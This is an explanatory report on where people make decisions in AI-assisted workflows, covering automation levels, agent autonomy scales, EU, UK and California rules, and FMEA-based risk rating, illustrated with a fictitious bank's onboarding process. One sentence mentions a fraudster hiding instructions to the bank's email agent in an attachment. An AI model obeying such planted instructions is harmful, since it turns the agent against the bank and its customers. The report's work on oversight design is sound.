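# Where humans decide in AI-assisted workflows, and how process diagrams show it

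## What a human decision point is in a workflow that uses AI

A workflow is the series of steps an organisation follows to handle a recurring kind of case, such as a loan application, a job application, an insurance claim or a software change. Organisations now give some of those steps to AI systems, which read incoming documents, score applicants or draft replies. Some use AI agents, which plan and carry out several steps with software tools to reach a goal. Whoever designs such a workflow has to choose which decisions people still make.

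A human decision point is a step at which the process cannot take effect or continue until someone in a specified role, such as a fraud investigator, has decided. The role must carry the authority to make that decision. If the software goes ahead without waiting for it, the step is not a human decision point, even if people can view the case on a dashboard.

People often use "human in the loop" for a human decision point and for several looser arrangements. Approval means that a person permits an action the AI has proposed but not yet carried out. Review means that a person examines an AI output and may accept, change or reject it. Monitoring means that a person watches a running system and can step in, but doesn't decide each case.

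### A bank that opens accounts

Jalali (2026), in *AI-Decision Checkpoints for AI-Augmented Business Process Management*, describes a teaching case for master's students at Stockholm University about customer onboarding at a fictitious retail bank. The case is useful because it is small but still has the awkward features of real onboarding, including regulation, scarce experts and messy documents. Because the bank is fictitious, the case is not evidence of how onboarding works in practice.

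Seven people run the process: a clerk, a credit investigator, two customer relations officers, an accounting assistant and two fraud investigators. Normally, the clerk registers a scanned request and the credit investigator checks the customer's credit through an outside service. Staff then activate the customer's profile and account in parallel and notify the customer. The fraud investigators review the case by hand against the bank's anti-money-laundering guidebooks only after these steps. The customer then gets full access, or the case goes to an external fraud investigation. The customer can withdraw until that investigation comes back positive.

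The bank has more applicants than this arrangement can handle, so it proposes using AI agents. One agent reads incoming emails, extracts the data from the attached forms and registers the request. Another screens applications for fraud by retrieving passages from the money-laundering rules and reasoning over them. A person handles the cases it flags. The bank's data scientists report that the screening agent has high recall, meaning that it flags most of the real frauds, but imperfect precision, meaning that some of the cases it flags are not frauds.

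Suppose 1,000 people apply and 10 of them are fraudsters. The agent flags 50 applications, including those of 9 fraudsters, so its recall is 90%. Its precision is only 18%, because the other 41 flagged applicants are honest. Those 41 are only about 4% of all honest applicants, but fraud is so rare that they still outnumber the fraudsters caught.

The investigators now review 50 files instead of 1,000. They can clear the 41 honest applicants among them, but they cannot catch the tenth fraudster, whose application is one of the 950 that nobody opens. Where the bank puts the decision point determines which of the agent's mistakes a person could catch.

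### Approval, review and monitoring at the same bank

Suppose the agent flags an application and proposes to refer it to the external investigators. If the referral cannot go out until a fraud investigator permits it, her permission is an approval. If she compares the agent's assessment with the guidebook and then accepts, changes or rejects it, she is reviewing it. If she clears a customer whom the agent had flagged, she is overriding the agent. Her manager may monitor the agent by watching a running count of the day's flags and switching the agent off if the count looks absurd.

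An approval is always a human decision point, because the action waits for it. A review is one only if the case waits for it. If the investigator reads the assessment a week after the software has referred the customer, her review is not a decision point, however carefully she reads, because nothing depended on it. Monitoring is not a human decision point either, because although the manager can stop the agent, no individual customer's case waits for the manager.

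The investigator may still follow the agent's output without checking it, a tendency researchers call automation bias. The definition specifies who has the power to hold a case, but how well people use that power has to be studied empirically.

### Six attributes of a decision point

Many process descriptions include a sentence like "A human reviews flagged cases," which leaves most of the design unspecified. A usable description needs six things: what the person decides, who that person is, what information they have, which options they have, by when they must answer, and what happens if they don't. Jalali's case provides some of these details for the bank's fraud review, but it includes no deadline and no rule for when the reviewer doesn't answer, so those two rows of the table are assumptions.

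| Attribute | Fraud review at the bank | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The decision | Whether a flagged applicant gets full access | Jalali |
| Who decides | One of the two fraud investigators | Jalali |
| Information | The application and the money-laundering guidebooks; the agent's flag, with the rule passages behind it | Jalali for the guidebooks; the rest assumed |
| Options | Grant full access, or refer the case to an external investigation | Jalali |
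| Deadline | Two working days after the flag | Assumed |
| No answer | Access stays restricted and the case passes to the other investigator | Assumed |

The last row is the easiest for designers to leave blank, and at this bank it would matter every week. When Jalali's students simulated the manual process, many groups found that the two-person fraud queue was the bottleneck and ran near full capacity, which makes late answers common.

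Keeping access restricted in the meantime has official support. In its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) suggests denying an agent's action by default when human supervisors are unreachable. This default is cautious about fraud, but on the invented numbers above, 41 of the 50 people it keeps waiting have done nothing wrong.

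The options given to the person also deserve more thought than they usually get. IMDA regards a yes or no as enough for straightforward actions, such as letting an agent open a database. For an agent's plan, it suggests that the person edit the plan before approving it, and for high-risk actions it suggests a written justification. Jalali's investigator has two options, and a real bank would probably want a third that lets her ask the customer for a missing document.

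### Before the output, before the effect, after the effect

A person can decide at three positions relative to the AI's work.

The earliest decision point comes before the AI produces its output, when a person decides whether the AI should handle the case, or on what terms. A clerk might register a barely legible scan by hand instead of passing it to the email agent. Deciding at this point keeps unsuitable cases away from the AI, but the clerk has to predict problems without seeing any result.

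The fraud review takes place after the AI produces its output but before that output takes effect. The agent has flagged the application, and full access is withheld until the investigator decides. She has something concrete to judge and can still prevent the harm, which is why most discussion of human oversight is about reviews at this point. The review adds delay and requires an expert's attention for every case.

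Once a result has taken effect, a person can only correct it. A customer who has lost access may appeal, or an investigator may check a random sample of the 950 unflagged applications. Appeals reveal false alarms because honest customers complain about them. A fraudster whom the agent cleared will not appeal, so only sampling has a chance of finding that case. Neither method delays the original result, but each can contain its own human decision point if the bank requires a person to decide before anyone reverses that result.

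These positions are relative to a particular effect. In the bank's case, the fraud review comes before the customer gets full access, but after staff have activated the account and told the customer. The review is early enough to stop a fraudster from getting full access, but one step too late to stop them from using the newly active account. Many of Jalali's student groups planned to move the fraud check earlier. An ordering problem like this is fairly easy to spot in a process diagram in BPMN (Business Process Model and Notation), the standard graphical language for such diagrams, but not in the sentence "a human reviews flagged cases", which leaves out the order of the steps.

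### Where the question comes from

Engineers were asking how to divide decisions between people and computers long before language models. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, studied the remote control of underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms. Fully autonomous robots for such work did not exist, and they looked for ways to get part of the benefit without them. They set out ten levels of automation. Most readers know a condensed version, which Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011), in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, reproduce. In paraphrase it runs:

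1. The computer offers no help, and the person does everything.
2. The computer lists all the options.
3. The computer narrows the options to a few.
4. The computer suggests one option.
5. The computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves.
6. The computer allows the person a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. The computer acts, then always informs the person.
8. The computer acts, and informs the person only on request.
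9. The computer acts, and informs the person only if it decides to.
10. The computer decides and acts without regard to the person.

For this report, level 5 counts as a human decision point and level 6 does not, although the investigator might see the same proposal and button at both. They differ only in the sixth attribute, what happens without an answer. If she doesn't respond, the system does nothing at level 5 but goes ahead with the action at level 6. A bank that clears a flagged customer automatically after two days has moved from level 5 to level 6, perhaps without anyone noticing.

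In his later book *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, Sheridan explains that he and Verplank wanted the list to counter the popular notion that a system is either automated or not. Critics had complained that the levels gave designers no guidance, and he replies that guidance was not the purpose of the original report.

Johnson and colleagues add that the original table ran to three pages and set out separately what the human and the computer each do: requesting options, getting them, selecting, approving, starting, telling. Its title limited it to "a single elemental decisive step". Later researchers dropped most of that detail and applied the numbers to whole systems. Johnson and colleagues think this was a mistake, and their view is persuasive because almost any machine counts as fully autonomous if its task is defined narrowly enough. The email agent, for example, may extract data from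 a form without help, but within onboarding as a whole it has only replaced the clerk's typing.

They also doubt that a higher number always means more power for the machine. A computer that only gathers options may have more power than its low level suggests if the person has no other way to learn what the options are. The screening agent is in this position. Formally, the investigator decides and the agent only flags files, but the agent has in effect decided about the 950 applicants whose files it does not flag.

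In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) split a task into four stages that a designer can automate to different degrees: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying out the action. They also warned that automation changes people's work rather than simply reducing it.

The bank's two agents work at different stages. The email agent mostly acquires information, and the screening agent analyses it. The investigator selects the decision for flagged cases, and software could then carry it out by opening full access. Each stage depends on the ones before it. If the email agent misreads a date of birth, the screening agent analyses the wrong date, and the investigator sees an assessment that looks sound but is based on that error. She will catch it only if she can see the original form as well as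 the extracted data.

### Degrees of human involvement with AI agents

AI agents make the older scale harder to apply, because an agent takes many steps in one run and chooses some of them itself. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng and colleagues, 2025) therefore classifies agents by the role left to the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. A consultant supplies expertise and preferences while the agent leads. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for ranking an organisation's own agents by risk, traces such scales back to Sheridan and Verplank and adopts the one by Feng and colleagues.

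IMDA cites the same work in its framework for Singapore but lists four degrees of human involvement, with no separate counterpart to the consultant:

- **Agent proposes, human operates.** The person reviews and approves every action.
- **Agent and human collaborate.** The agent needs approval at significant steps, such as writing to a database or making a payment, and the person can pause it or take over at any time.
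- **Agent operates, human approves.** The agent stops for approval only when something fails or a step is critical: before it deletes a database, say, or pays out more than a preset sum.
- **Agent operates, human observes.** The agent needs no approval, though someone may audit its actions afterwards.

These degrees describe a whole run, whereas Sheridan and Verplank's levels describe one step. An approval in any of the first three degrees works like level 5 on the older scale, and the degrees differ mainly in how many steps have such an approval. IMDA also distinguishes an agent's autonomy from its action-space, the range of things its tools and permissions allow it to do. An agent that can only read the bank's files and one that can also close accounts may both run under "human observes", but the consequences would be very different if they went wrong.

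The bank's screening agent can fall under two degrees. For flagged applicants it runs under "human approves", because an investigator must approve full access. If the bank lets unflagged applicants through automatically, the agent runs under "human observes" for them. Unflagged applicants are 95% of customers in the invented figures, so a bank that reported only "human approves" would be accurately describing only 50 cases in 1,000.

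## Where law and official guidance require a human decision

The law partly determines whether the bank may let those 950 applicants through without anyone opening their files. Few laws require a person at a particular step, but most attach consequences to the order in which software and people act. For example, an employer whose software rejects applicants and who offers a human appeal afterwards has different duties from one whose recruiter decides before any rejection goes out.

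### When a score is already the decision

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) governs how organisations use personal data. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The regulation's two examples are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruiting without human intervention.

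Article 22 is worded as a right but works as a prohibition, so an organisation can breach it even if nobody complains. Three exceptions allow software to decide alone: the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it and provides safeguards, or the person explicitly consents. Under any of them, the person must at least be able to give their view, contest the decision and have a human intervene.

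Article 22 therefore allows for a human role at two points. If a person really makes the decision before it takes effect, the decision isn't solely automated and the prohibition doesn't apply. If software decides under an exception, a person must be available afterwards to anyone who asks.

An organization can fail to comply even if an employee confirms the software's output at the end of the process, which would seem to be the least expensive approach. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) showed why in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that scores how likely a person is to repay a loan. A woman the court calls OQ could not get a loan after SCHUFA had passed negative information about her to the lender. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and delete entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the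 score and outlined its method, but withheld the individual factors and their weights as a trade secret. It added that it only supplied information, and that its business partners made the actual decisions.

The CJEU disagreed about who had decided, and read "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a score. The calculation was profiling, which means using personal data automatically to evaluate someone. On the score's effect on OQ, the German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refuse a loan when the score is too low. The CJEU concluded that when a lender "draws strongly" on a score in this way, producing the score is itself the automated decision.

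The court also considered what would happen if the score counted only as preparation for the bank's decision. Article 22 wouldn't apply to the agency, because it doesn't lend money. The bank couldn't explain the score because it generally doesn't know how the agency arrived at it, so an applicant would have nobody to ask why her score was low.

The bank in the running example is close to this situation, because its credit investigator checks every customer through an outside credit service. Formally, the investigator decides after the score arrives and before the customer hears anything. But if the bank turns away nearly everyone with a low score, the credit service made the legally relevant decision one step earlier, when it produced the score, and the investigator's signature doesn't change that.

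How far the judgment reaches depends on how lenders behave. A commentary on Verfassungsblog (2023), a blog on constitutional law, points out that the score counted as a decision because of a factual finding that low scores led almost automatically to refusals. Suppose 200 applicants have low scores. If the investigator refuses 196 of them, the case looks like SCHUFA's. If she asks for payslips and accepts 70, the credit agency can fairly argue that its score was only one input. Oddly, an agency's compliance therefore depends partly on what its customers' employees do.

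The court set no percentage, and a percentage alone would be poor evidence. An investigator who carefully reviews very accurate scores would agree with nearly all of them, so her override rate could be as low as that of someone who never opens a file. The bank would need a record of what each person examined to tell the two apart.

Part of the court's reasoning depends on there being separate companies. When the bank runs its own screening agent, it holds all the information itself, and the question is whether a person takes a real part in the decision. Nobody takes part in the decisions on the 950 unflagged applicants. Article 22 also covers decisions that applicants welcome, so opening an account automatically may well count as a decision with legal effects. The bank would then need one of the exceptions, which could be that the decision is necessary for a contract or that a national law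 authorises automated fraud monitoring.

Article 22 may change. In October 2026, the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the member states' position on simplifying data protection rules, but that position is not yet law.

### What makes human involvement real

In joint guidelines in 2018, Europe's data protection authorities interpreted Article 22 to mean that human involvement counts only if it is more than a token gesture. The person must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data.

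The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, issued practical guidance on human intervention in July 2025, after a public consultation. According to Digital Government's *Practical guidelines for algorithmic decision-making* (2025), a notice on a Dutch government website, human intervention should actively help the decision-making process and not be merely symbolic. The authority offers organisations examples and questions about people, technology, design, process and governance.

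If the intervention has to contribute something, its timing matters. Someone who takes part before the software produces an output can help decide which information counts and whether the software suits the case. Someone who receives a finished output can accept it or look for a reason to reject it, but the output may omit the fact that would justify rejecting it. Checking a finished output therefore contributes little unless the reviewer has the whole file, the time to read it and the power to disagree.

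### What the AI Act demands of the design

The GDPR applies to decisions about people, while the EU AI Act applies to AI systems. Most of the Act's duties concern systems it classifies as high-risk. A system can fall into that category because its use is listed in Annex III, which covers sensitive areas including recruitment, credit scoring, education and law enforcement. The Act places duties on the provider, which develops the system (or has it developed) and supplies it under its own name, and on the deployer, which uses it.

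Article 14 requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. These people must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret its output correctly and remain aware of automation bias. They must be able to disregard, override or reverse the output in any particular situation, and to halt the system safely. The provider can build oversight measures into the product or specify them for the deployer to put in place. How strict the measures must be depends on the risk, the system's autonomy and the context.

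Article 14 also recognises the power to reverse a result after it takes effect, so it does not create a general duty to have a person decide every case. Some systems at level 7 of Sheridan and Verplank's scale, where the computer acts and then informs the person, could comply if the risk is low enough. But a person cannot override an irreversible action once it is complete, so before taking such an action, the software has to give a person the chance to stop it.

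Article 14(5) is much more specific. It covers remote biometric identification, in which software identifies people, typically at a distance and without their active involvement, by comparing their faces or other bodily features with a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. This is an approval with two approvers. "Separately" suggests that the second person has to examine the match rather than just countersign the first person's conclusion. EU or national law can lift the requirement for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum on the grounds that it is disproportionate.

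The bank probably won't need two approvers when it checks a new customer's identity, because the check only confirms that the customer is who they claim to be. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) distinguish this kind of check, called verification, from identification. An automated border gate performs verification when it compares a traveller's face with their passport photo. If the gate also compares the face with a criminal database, it performs remote biometric identification.

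Article 26(2) requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need. Suppose a provider sells recruitment software with a clear override button, but the employer deploying it assigns oversight to a trainee whose manager forbids changes to the ranking. The provider may have met its duty under Article 14, but the employer has not met its duty under Article 26(2).

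### Exceptions for AI that prepares or follows human work

A system whose use is listed in Annex III can avoid high-risk status under Article 6(3) if it meets one of four conditions, which the provider must show. Each condition depends on what the AI does before, during or after a human assessment. The examples come from the European Commission's draft.

| The AI's task | When it happens | Inside the exception | Outside the exception |
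|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation, Article 6(3)(d) | Before the human assessment | Finding the legal provisions relevant to a benefits claim | Recommending how to decide the claim |
| Narrow procedural task, 6(3)(a) | Before or during it | Sorting school applications by grade applied for | Scoring or ranking the material, or labelling documents "useful" and "less useful" |
| Improving finished human work, 6(3)(b) | After it | Flagging contradictions in a finished decision | Offering a substantially different solution |
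| Detecting patterns in past decisions, 6(3)(c) | After it | Comparing completed eligibility checks with earlier ones | Proposing outcomes for live cases |

The exceptions do not cover an AI that evaluates the case itself and gives its evaluation to the person who decides. In the Commission's view, a system that produces a specific recommendation plays a decisive role in the decision, so its work is not preparatory. For a similar reason, the CJEU refused to treat SCHUFA's score as merely preparatory, although it was interpreting a different law.

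The condition on decision patterns requires an extra human step. After a person completes an assessment and the AI compares it with past practice, a person must carry out a "proper" review before anything in the original assessment changes. The Commission takes this to mean re-examining the elements of the first assessment as well as the discrepancy the AI found, so changing a decision simply because the software flagged it is not enough.

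None of the four exceptions applies to a system that profiles people. They therefore don't cover most software that scores individuals, since scoring someone's reliability or likely performance is profiling. The provider itself assesses whether an exception applies, but must document the assessment and register the system in an EU database. Market surveillance authorities can check the classification and fine a provider that misclassified a system to avoid the rules.

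Splitting a system into harmless-looking parts doesn't help either, because the draft treats several AI systems as one if their joint outputs materially influence an individual decision. This includes AI agents that work through linked actions. Suppose the bank connected its email agent to a credit-scoring system. Turning a messy form into structured data is a standard example of a narrow procedural task. But if the extracted data fed a score that shaped the lending decision, the bank's supplier could not rely on that description of the extraction step alone.

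### Why a human signature does not remove high-risk status

According to the European Commission's draft guidance, a provider cannot avoid high-risk status by requiring a person to approve every output. Classification depends on the provider's intended purpose for the system, and adding a person doesn't change that purpose. Human oversight is also one of the duties that follow from high-risk status, so it would be odd if a provider could avoid the status by promising oversight.

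One can reasonably argue that the risk the law is concerned with should be lower if a competent person really does decide each case. Article 6(3) seems to reflect similar reasoning, because its exceptions are for systems that do not materially influence the outcome. The Commission accepts this only in part, saying that the type and degree of human involvement can help to show that the AI's task is narrow or preparatory, but can't make up for a task that is neither. This seems right, because an approval button is easy to add to a workflow and shows little about how much the AI influences the person who clicks it.

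The guidelines are not binding, and only the CJEU can give an authoritative interpretation. The Commission published them in draft on 19 May 2026, and Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026) still described them as draft guidance on 12 November 2026.

The bank's fraud review probably falls outside these rules. Annex III excludes systems for detecting financial fraud from its entry on credit scoring. The draft also gives the example of an accounting firm that uses AI to meet its legal duty to detect money laundering. The firm acts on its own behalf, not on behalf of the police, so its system isn't high-risk under the law enforcement heading. On this reading, Article 14 would apply to the credit score the bank buys but not to its own fraud agent. Article 22 of the GDPR can still apply to both.

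The duties for high-risk systems are not yet in force. The Digital Omnibus on AI, which amended the AI Act in 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices and lifts. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, gives late technical standards as one reason for the delay. Only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management, had appeared by then.

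The new dates apply even if the remaining standards are late. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), a high-risk system on the market before the relevant date generally comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards. An employer could therefore keep using older recruitment software for years without Article 14's protections, though the GDPR would still apply.

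### The United Kingdom: a person before the decision, or safeguards after it

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which have been in force since 5 February 2026. Under the new articles, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". A decision is significant if it has a legal effect or a similarly significant one.

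In the EU, a decision that is both solely automated and significant is unlawful unless an exception applies. In the UK, such a decision is generally lawful if the organisation informs the person about it and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. The UK has kept its old restriction mainly for decisions that use sensitive information, such as health data or ethnic origin. For these, the organisation needs explicit consent or must meet stricter conditions, including a substantial public interest.

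The UK text distinguishes *involvement* from *intervention*. Involvement is part of "the taking of the decision", so it has to happen before the decision is made. Intervention is a safeguard for someone about whom an automated decision has already been made. Even a good human review on appeal therefore doesn't change the fact that the original decision was automated.

The Act doesn't define "meaningful", but it requires organisations to consider how far they reach the decision by profiling. This makes it harder to rely on a person who mostly follows a score. The government can specify by regulation, with Parliament's approval, which situations do or don't count as meaningful involvement.

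The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, applies the same test in its draft guidance of 31 March 2026, *Automated decision-making, including profiling*. The draft covers how organisations can tell whether a decision is solely automated, and what safeguards they must provide if it is. The ICO published it for consultation and plans to withdraw its previous guidance once the draft is final. It also intends the new guidance to inform a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions.

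The same Act sets a much weaker test for the intelligence services. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process gives no human an opportunity to accept, reject or influence them. A system that acts unless someone vetoes it within an hour, level 6 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, would therefore never count as entirely automated, even if nobody used the veto. An employer could hardly call an unused veto meaningful involvement under Article 22A.

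The law expressly allows police forces and other law enforcement bodies to make the human decision after the automated one in some cases. They can omit the usual safeguards when these would, for example, prejudice an investigation, provided they reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, with meaningful human involvement.

### California: a definition of the reviewer

California's rules on automated decision-making technology are more explicit about what the reviewer has to do. The state's privacy agency completed the rules in September 2025, and businesses that already use the technology for significant decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply. Significant decisions include those about hiring, pay, lending, housing, education and healthcare.

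The rules apply to technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, meaning that the business uses the output to decide without human involvement. A person counts as involved only if they know how to interpret and use the output, analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision. If any of these conditions is not met, the business is using automated decision-making technology under the rules, whatever its process diagram shows.

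The business must then tell people before it uses the technology on them and explain its use on request. It must usually also let them opt out, but it can instead offer an appeal to a human with the power to overturn the decision. Employers have a separate exception for hiring, if they use the technology only to assess a candidate's ability to do the job and it works for that purpose without unlawful discrimination.

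Unlike the SCHUFA judgment, California's definition starts from a finished output, so a reviewer who sees the score first can still count as involved, depending on the analysis they do afterward.

### One hiring process under EU and UK law

Suppose a company with offices in Germany and the UK advertises an accounting job and receives 500 applications. It buys software that scores each CV and recommends 40 people for interview.

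In the simplest version, the software sends the other 460 people a rejection overnight. In Germany, this is a solely automated decision with a significant effect, and it closely matches the GDPR's example of online recruiting. The company would need an exception. It might argue that automation is necessary for concluding a contract. The European authorities' 2018 guidelines accept that tens of thousands of applications could make an automated first sift necessary, but 500 is far fewer. At four minutes each, a recruiter could read the 460 unsuccessful applications in about 31 hours.

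The UK office can run the same process lawfully if it provides the four safeguards and the software doesn't use sensitive data. The office could easily breach the second condition by accident, because applicants mention disabilities and trade union roles in their CVs. A person reviews a rejection only after the software has made it, and only if the applicant asks.

Now suppose a recruiter spends an hour on the list of rejections and approves it before the software sends them. This is a human decision point in the sense used so far, because the rejections wait for her approval. It is still unlikely to satisfy either law, because she has less than eight seconds per person, which is too little time to consider the relevant data, and the software's profiling determines almost every outcome. In Germany, the company has probably made 460 unlawful decisions, whereas in the UK it has made 460 automated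 decisions, which are lawful if it has provided the safeguards. The risk for the UK office is that it relied on the recruiter's approval to make the decisions human and never set up the safeguards.

In a third version, the recruiter reads each application and notes her own view before the software shows her its score. She can invite anyone she likes, and no rejection goes out until she has decided. This gives the company a strong argument in both countries that a person made the decision. It also uses up most of the time the software was supposed to save. The company could save some of that time by having her read only the applications near the cut-off, but then the software alone would decide about everyone who scored lower.

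The AI Act treats all three versions alike. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists CV-sorting software for recruitment among its high-risk examples, and because the software profiles applicants, none of the Article 6(3) exceptions applies. From 2 December 2027, the provider must comply with Article 14 and the German office with Article 26(2), subject to the rule for older systems. The Act also requires the company to inform workers before it uses such a system in the workplace. If the company had used a general-purpose chatbot to rank the CVs instead of buying recruitment software, it might have taken on the provider's duties by changing the chatbot's intended purpose.

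A tool that only filed each application under the advertised job and returned incomplete forms to the applicant would have a good chance of avoiding high-risk status. The Commission's draft lists sorting applications into fixed categories and flagging incomplete forms as narrow procedural tasks. The recruiter would then have 500 applications to read, sorted by job.

### From rule to order of steps

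| Rule | Constraint on the order of steps | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22 and SCHUFA | A person free to depart from the score decides before any significant effect. Under an exception, software may decide first, with a person available afterwards. | In force |
| AI Act Article 6(3) | To avoid high-risk status, the AI only prepares, handles a narrow procedural task, or follows a completed human assessment. It does not profile people. | 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses |
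| AI Act Articles 14 and 26(2) | A competent person can override or reverse an output and stop the system. If nobody can undo an action, the override has to come before it. | 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses |
| AI Act Article 14(5) | Two people separately confirm a biometric match before anyone acts on it, unless the law provides otherwise. | 2 December 2027 |
| UK Articles 22A to 22D | A person is meaningfully involved before the decision exists, or safeguards follow it. Sensitive data need a person beforehand unless a strict condition applies. | In force |
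| California's rules | A person analyses the output and other relevant information before the decision. Otherwise, notice comes before use, usually with an opt-out or a human appeal. | 1 January 2027 for existing uses |
| Dutch guidance | A person takes part while they can still contribute to the decision. | Published July 2025; guidance only |

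## Choosing the steps that need a human

The law settles only a few of the bank's steps. For the rest, the bank has to work out where a person's decision is worth the delay and the staff time. It can do so in five stages, which combine process modelling, an older engineering method for analysing failures, and recent guidance on AI agents:

1. Map the process as people carry it out now.
2. Mark each step where AI could act.
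3. List the ways each marked step could fail.
4. Rate each failure by how much harm it does, whether anyone can undo it, and how likely someone is to notice it in time.
5. Choose where a person decides, if anywhere, and in what form.

### From a map to a list of failures

The map should show who performs each step, what they receive and what they pass on. It should also include work that no manual mentions. Suppose the bank's clerk sometimes spots a forged payslip while typing in a request. If the map shows only "register request", the bank will give that step to the email agent and lose a fraud check it didn't know about.

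To find steps where AI could act, Jalali suggests looking for work that is repetitive, handles a lot of data, requires much knowledge or depends on scarce experts. Few people will mind handing over repetitive work such as typing. But when a step depends on scarce experts, few other people can tell whether the AI got it right, so the steps where AI would save the most expert time are often the ones that most need an expert to check the result.

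The list of failures should describe specific wrong results, because a designer can't act on "the agent is inaccurate". *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) traces failures to data, models, tools, operating environments, attackers, governance, and human and organisational processes. For the email agent, a new version of the form might move a field, and the agent would read the wrong one. The model might invent a missing postcode. The registration system might time out and register the same customer twice. A fraudster might hide instructions to the agent in an attachment. If the agent rejects a form, the clerk and the customer relations officer might each assume the other is dealing with it.

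### Rating the failures

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), which comes from safety-critical industries such as aerospace and carmaking, is one established way to do the rating. A failure mode is a particular way a step can go wrong. *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, an article on whether the method's results are valid, sets out the usual steps. A team from several disciplines picks a process, usually a high-risk one, and draws it as a flowchart. It then identifies possible failures with their causes and effects, and scores each failure for severity, probability and detectability, usually from 1 to 10. A high detectability score means the failure is *hard* to detect.

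The team multiplies the three scores to get a risk priority number. The result lies between 1 and 1,000, and users assume that a higher number means a higher risk (*An Assessment of RPN Prioritization*, 2005). People then often work on whichever problem has the largest number, a practice Wheeler (2011) criticises in *Problems With Risk Priority Numbers*.

Two invented failures at the bank show what can go wrong:

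| Failure | Severity | Probability | Difficulty of detection | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The screening agent clears a fraudster | 9 | 2 | 9 | 162 |
| The email agent misspells a street name | 3 | 8 | 7 | 168 |

These numbers rank the street name problem above the missed fraudster. The scores are ordinal, so a 9 is worse than a 3 but not necessarily three times as bad. An article in Quality Digest, a magazine on quality management, points out that multiplying the scores is invalid because it assumes meaningful distances between them. The ranking is also fragile. If the team had given the missed fraudster a 10 for severity, the product would have been 180 and the order would have flipped. *An Assessment of RPN Prioritization* concludes that the method is easy to apply but "seriously flawed from a technical perspective".

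A team can drop the multiplication, which is the faulty part, and keep the rest. *A new approach for evaluation of risk priorities of failure modes* (Franceschini and Galetto, 2001) ranks failures directly from qualitative ratings, without converting them to arbitrary numbers. According to Sensemore's *FMEA RPN calculator*, a vendor's web page, a newer car industry handbook has teams look up the three ratings together in a table, so that low scores on the other two cannot cancel out a high severity. *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (2026), which adapts FMEA to AI agents, still multiplies severity, probability and exposure to set priorities, but it sends any failure in the top two severity levels to human review, regardless of its other ratings.

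The bank should keep the ratings separate when choosing human decision points, and add reversibility, which classic FMEA doesn't score. The probability of an error also matters, but a new agent has no record at this bank, so an early score is mostly a guess. In the meantime, the team can use the factors that IMDA associates with more frequent errors, such as complex tasks, more freedom for the agent and exposure to outside systems. Measured error rates become useful later, when the bank sets the threshold for sending cases to a person.

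### From ratings to a person's role

The severity rating indicates whether a step justifies a person's time at all. Reversibility determines whether that person has to decide before the step takes effect or can correct it afterwards. Detectability affects what the person needs to see, such as the original form as well as the extracted data, and whether the bank can rely on complaints to reveal errors.

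Dayos, a company that automates business software, describes a similar method in a case study in IMDA's framework. It scored every type of internal IT request on the severity of a mistake, its reversibility and whether a person could realistically review each step. The scores produced three tiers:

- **Low severity, fully reversible (60% of requests).** For a password reset, say, the agent proposes a solution and the employee who asked confirms it. No engineer takes part, but a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks.
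- **Moderate severity, partly reversible (30%).** The agent diagnoses a failed connection, for example, and proposes a fix. An engineer has to approve it before anything runs.
- **High severity, hard to reverse (10%).** People handle security changes and the release of new software without the agent.

The top tier is for steps that are too dangerous to give to an agent, even with an approver. Dayos reports saving $121,000 a year in licence fees but gives no error rates, so the case shows how a company can turn ratings into roles, but not whether it chose the right roles.

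### Singapore's four triggers for approval

IMDA's framework, in version 1.5 of May 2026, offers a shorter route. It suggests requiring a person's approval in four situations:

- **High stakes.** The agent is about to edit sensitive data, make a final decision in a field such as healthcare or law, or do something that could create legal liability.
- **Irreversibility.** The agent is about to delete data permanently, send a message or make a payment.
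- **Atypical behaviour.** The agent opens a database outside its task, for instance, or picks a delivery route twice as long as the median.
- **Limits set by the user.** A user asks to approve any purchase above a certain amount, for example.

A designer can find most high-stakes and irreversible steps on the process map in advance. Atypical behaviour can occur at any step, so it has no fixed place on the map. The designer has to specify what counts as unusual, have software watch for it throughout, and name the person who receives any case it stops. Users' limits add to the organisation's own. For example, a cautious bank customer could ask for extra approvals, but shouldn't be able to switch off the ones the bank requires.

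Applying the triggers still requires judgment. Irreversibility matters when it comes with real harm. A bank that applied the irreversibility trigger literally would need a person to approve every welcome email, because nobody can unsend an email.

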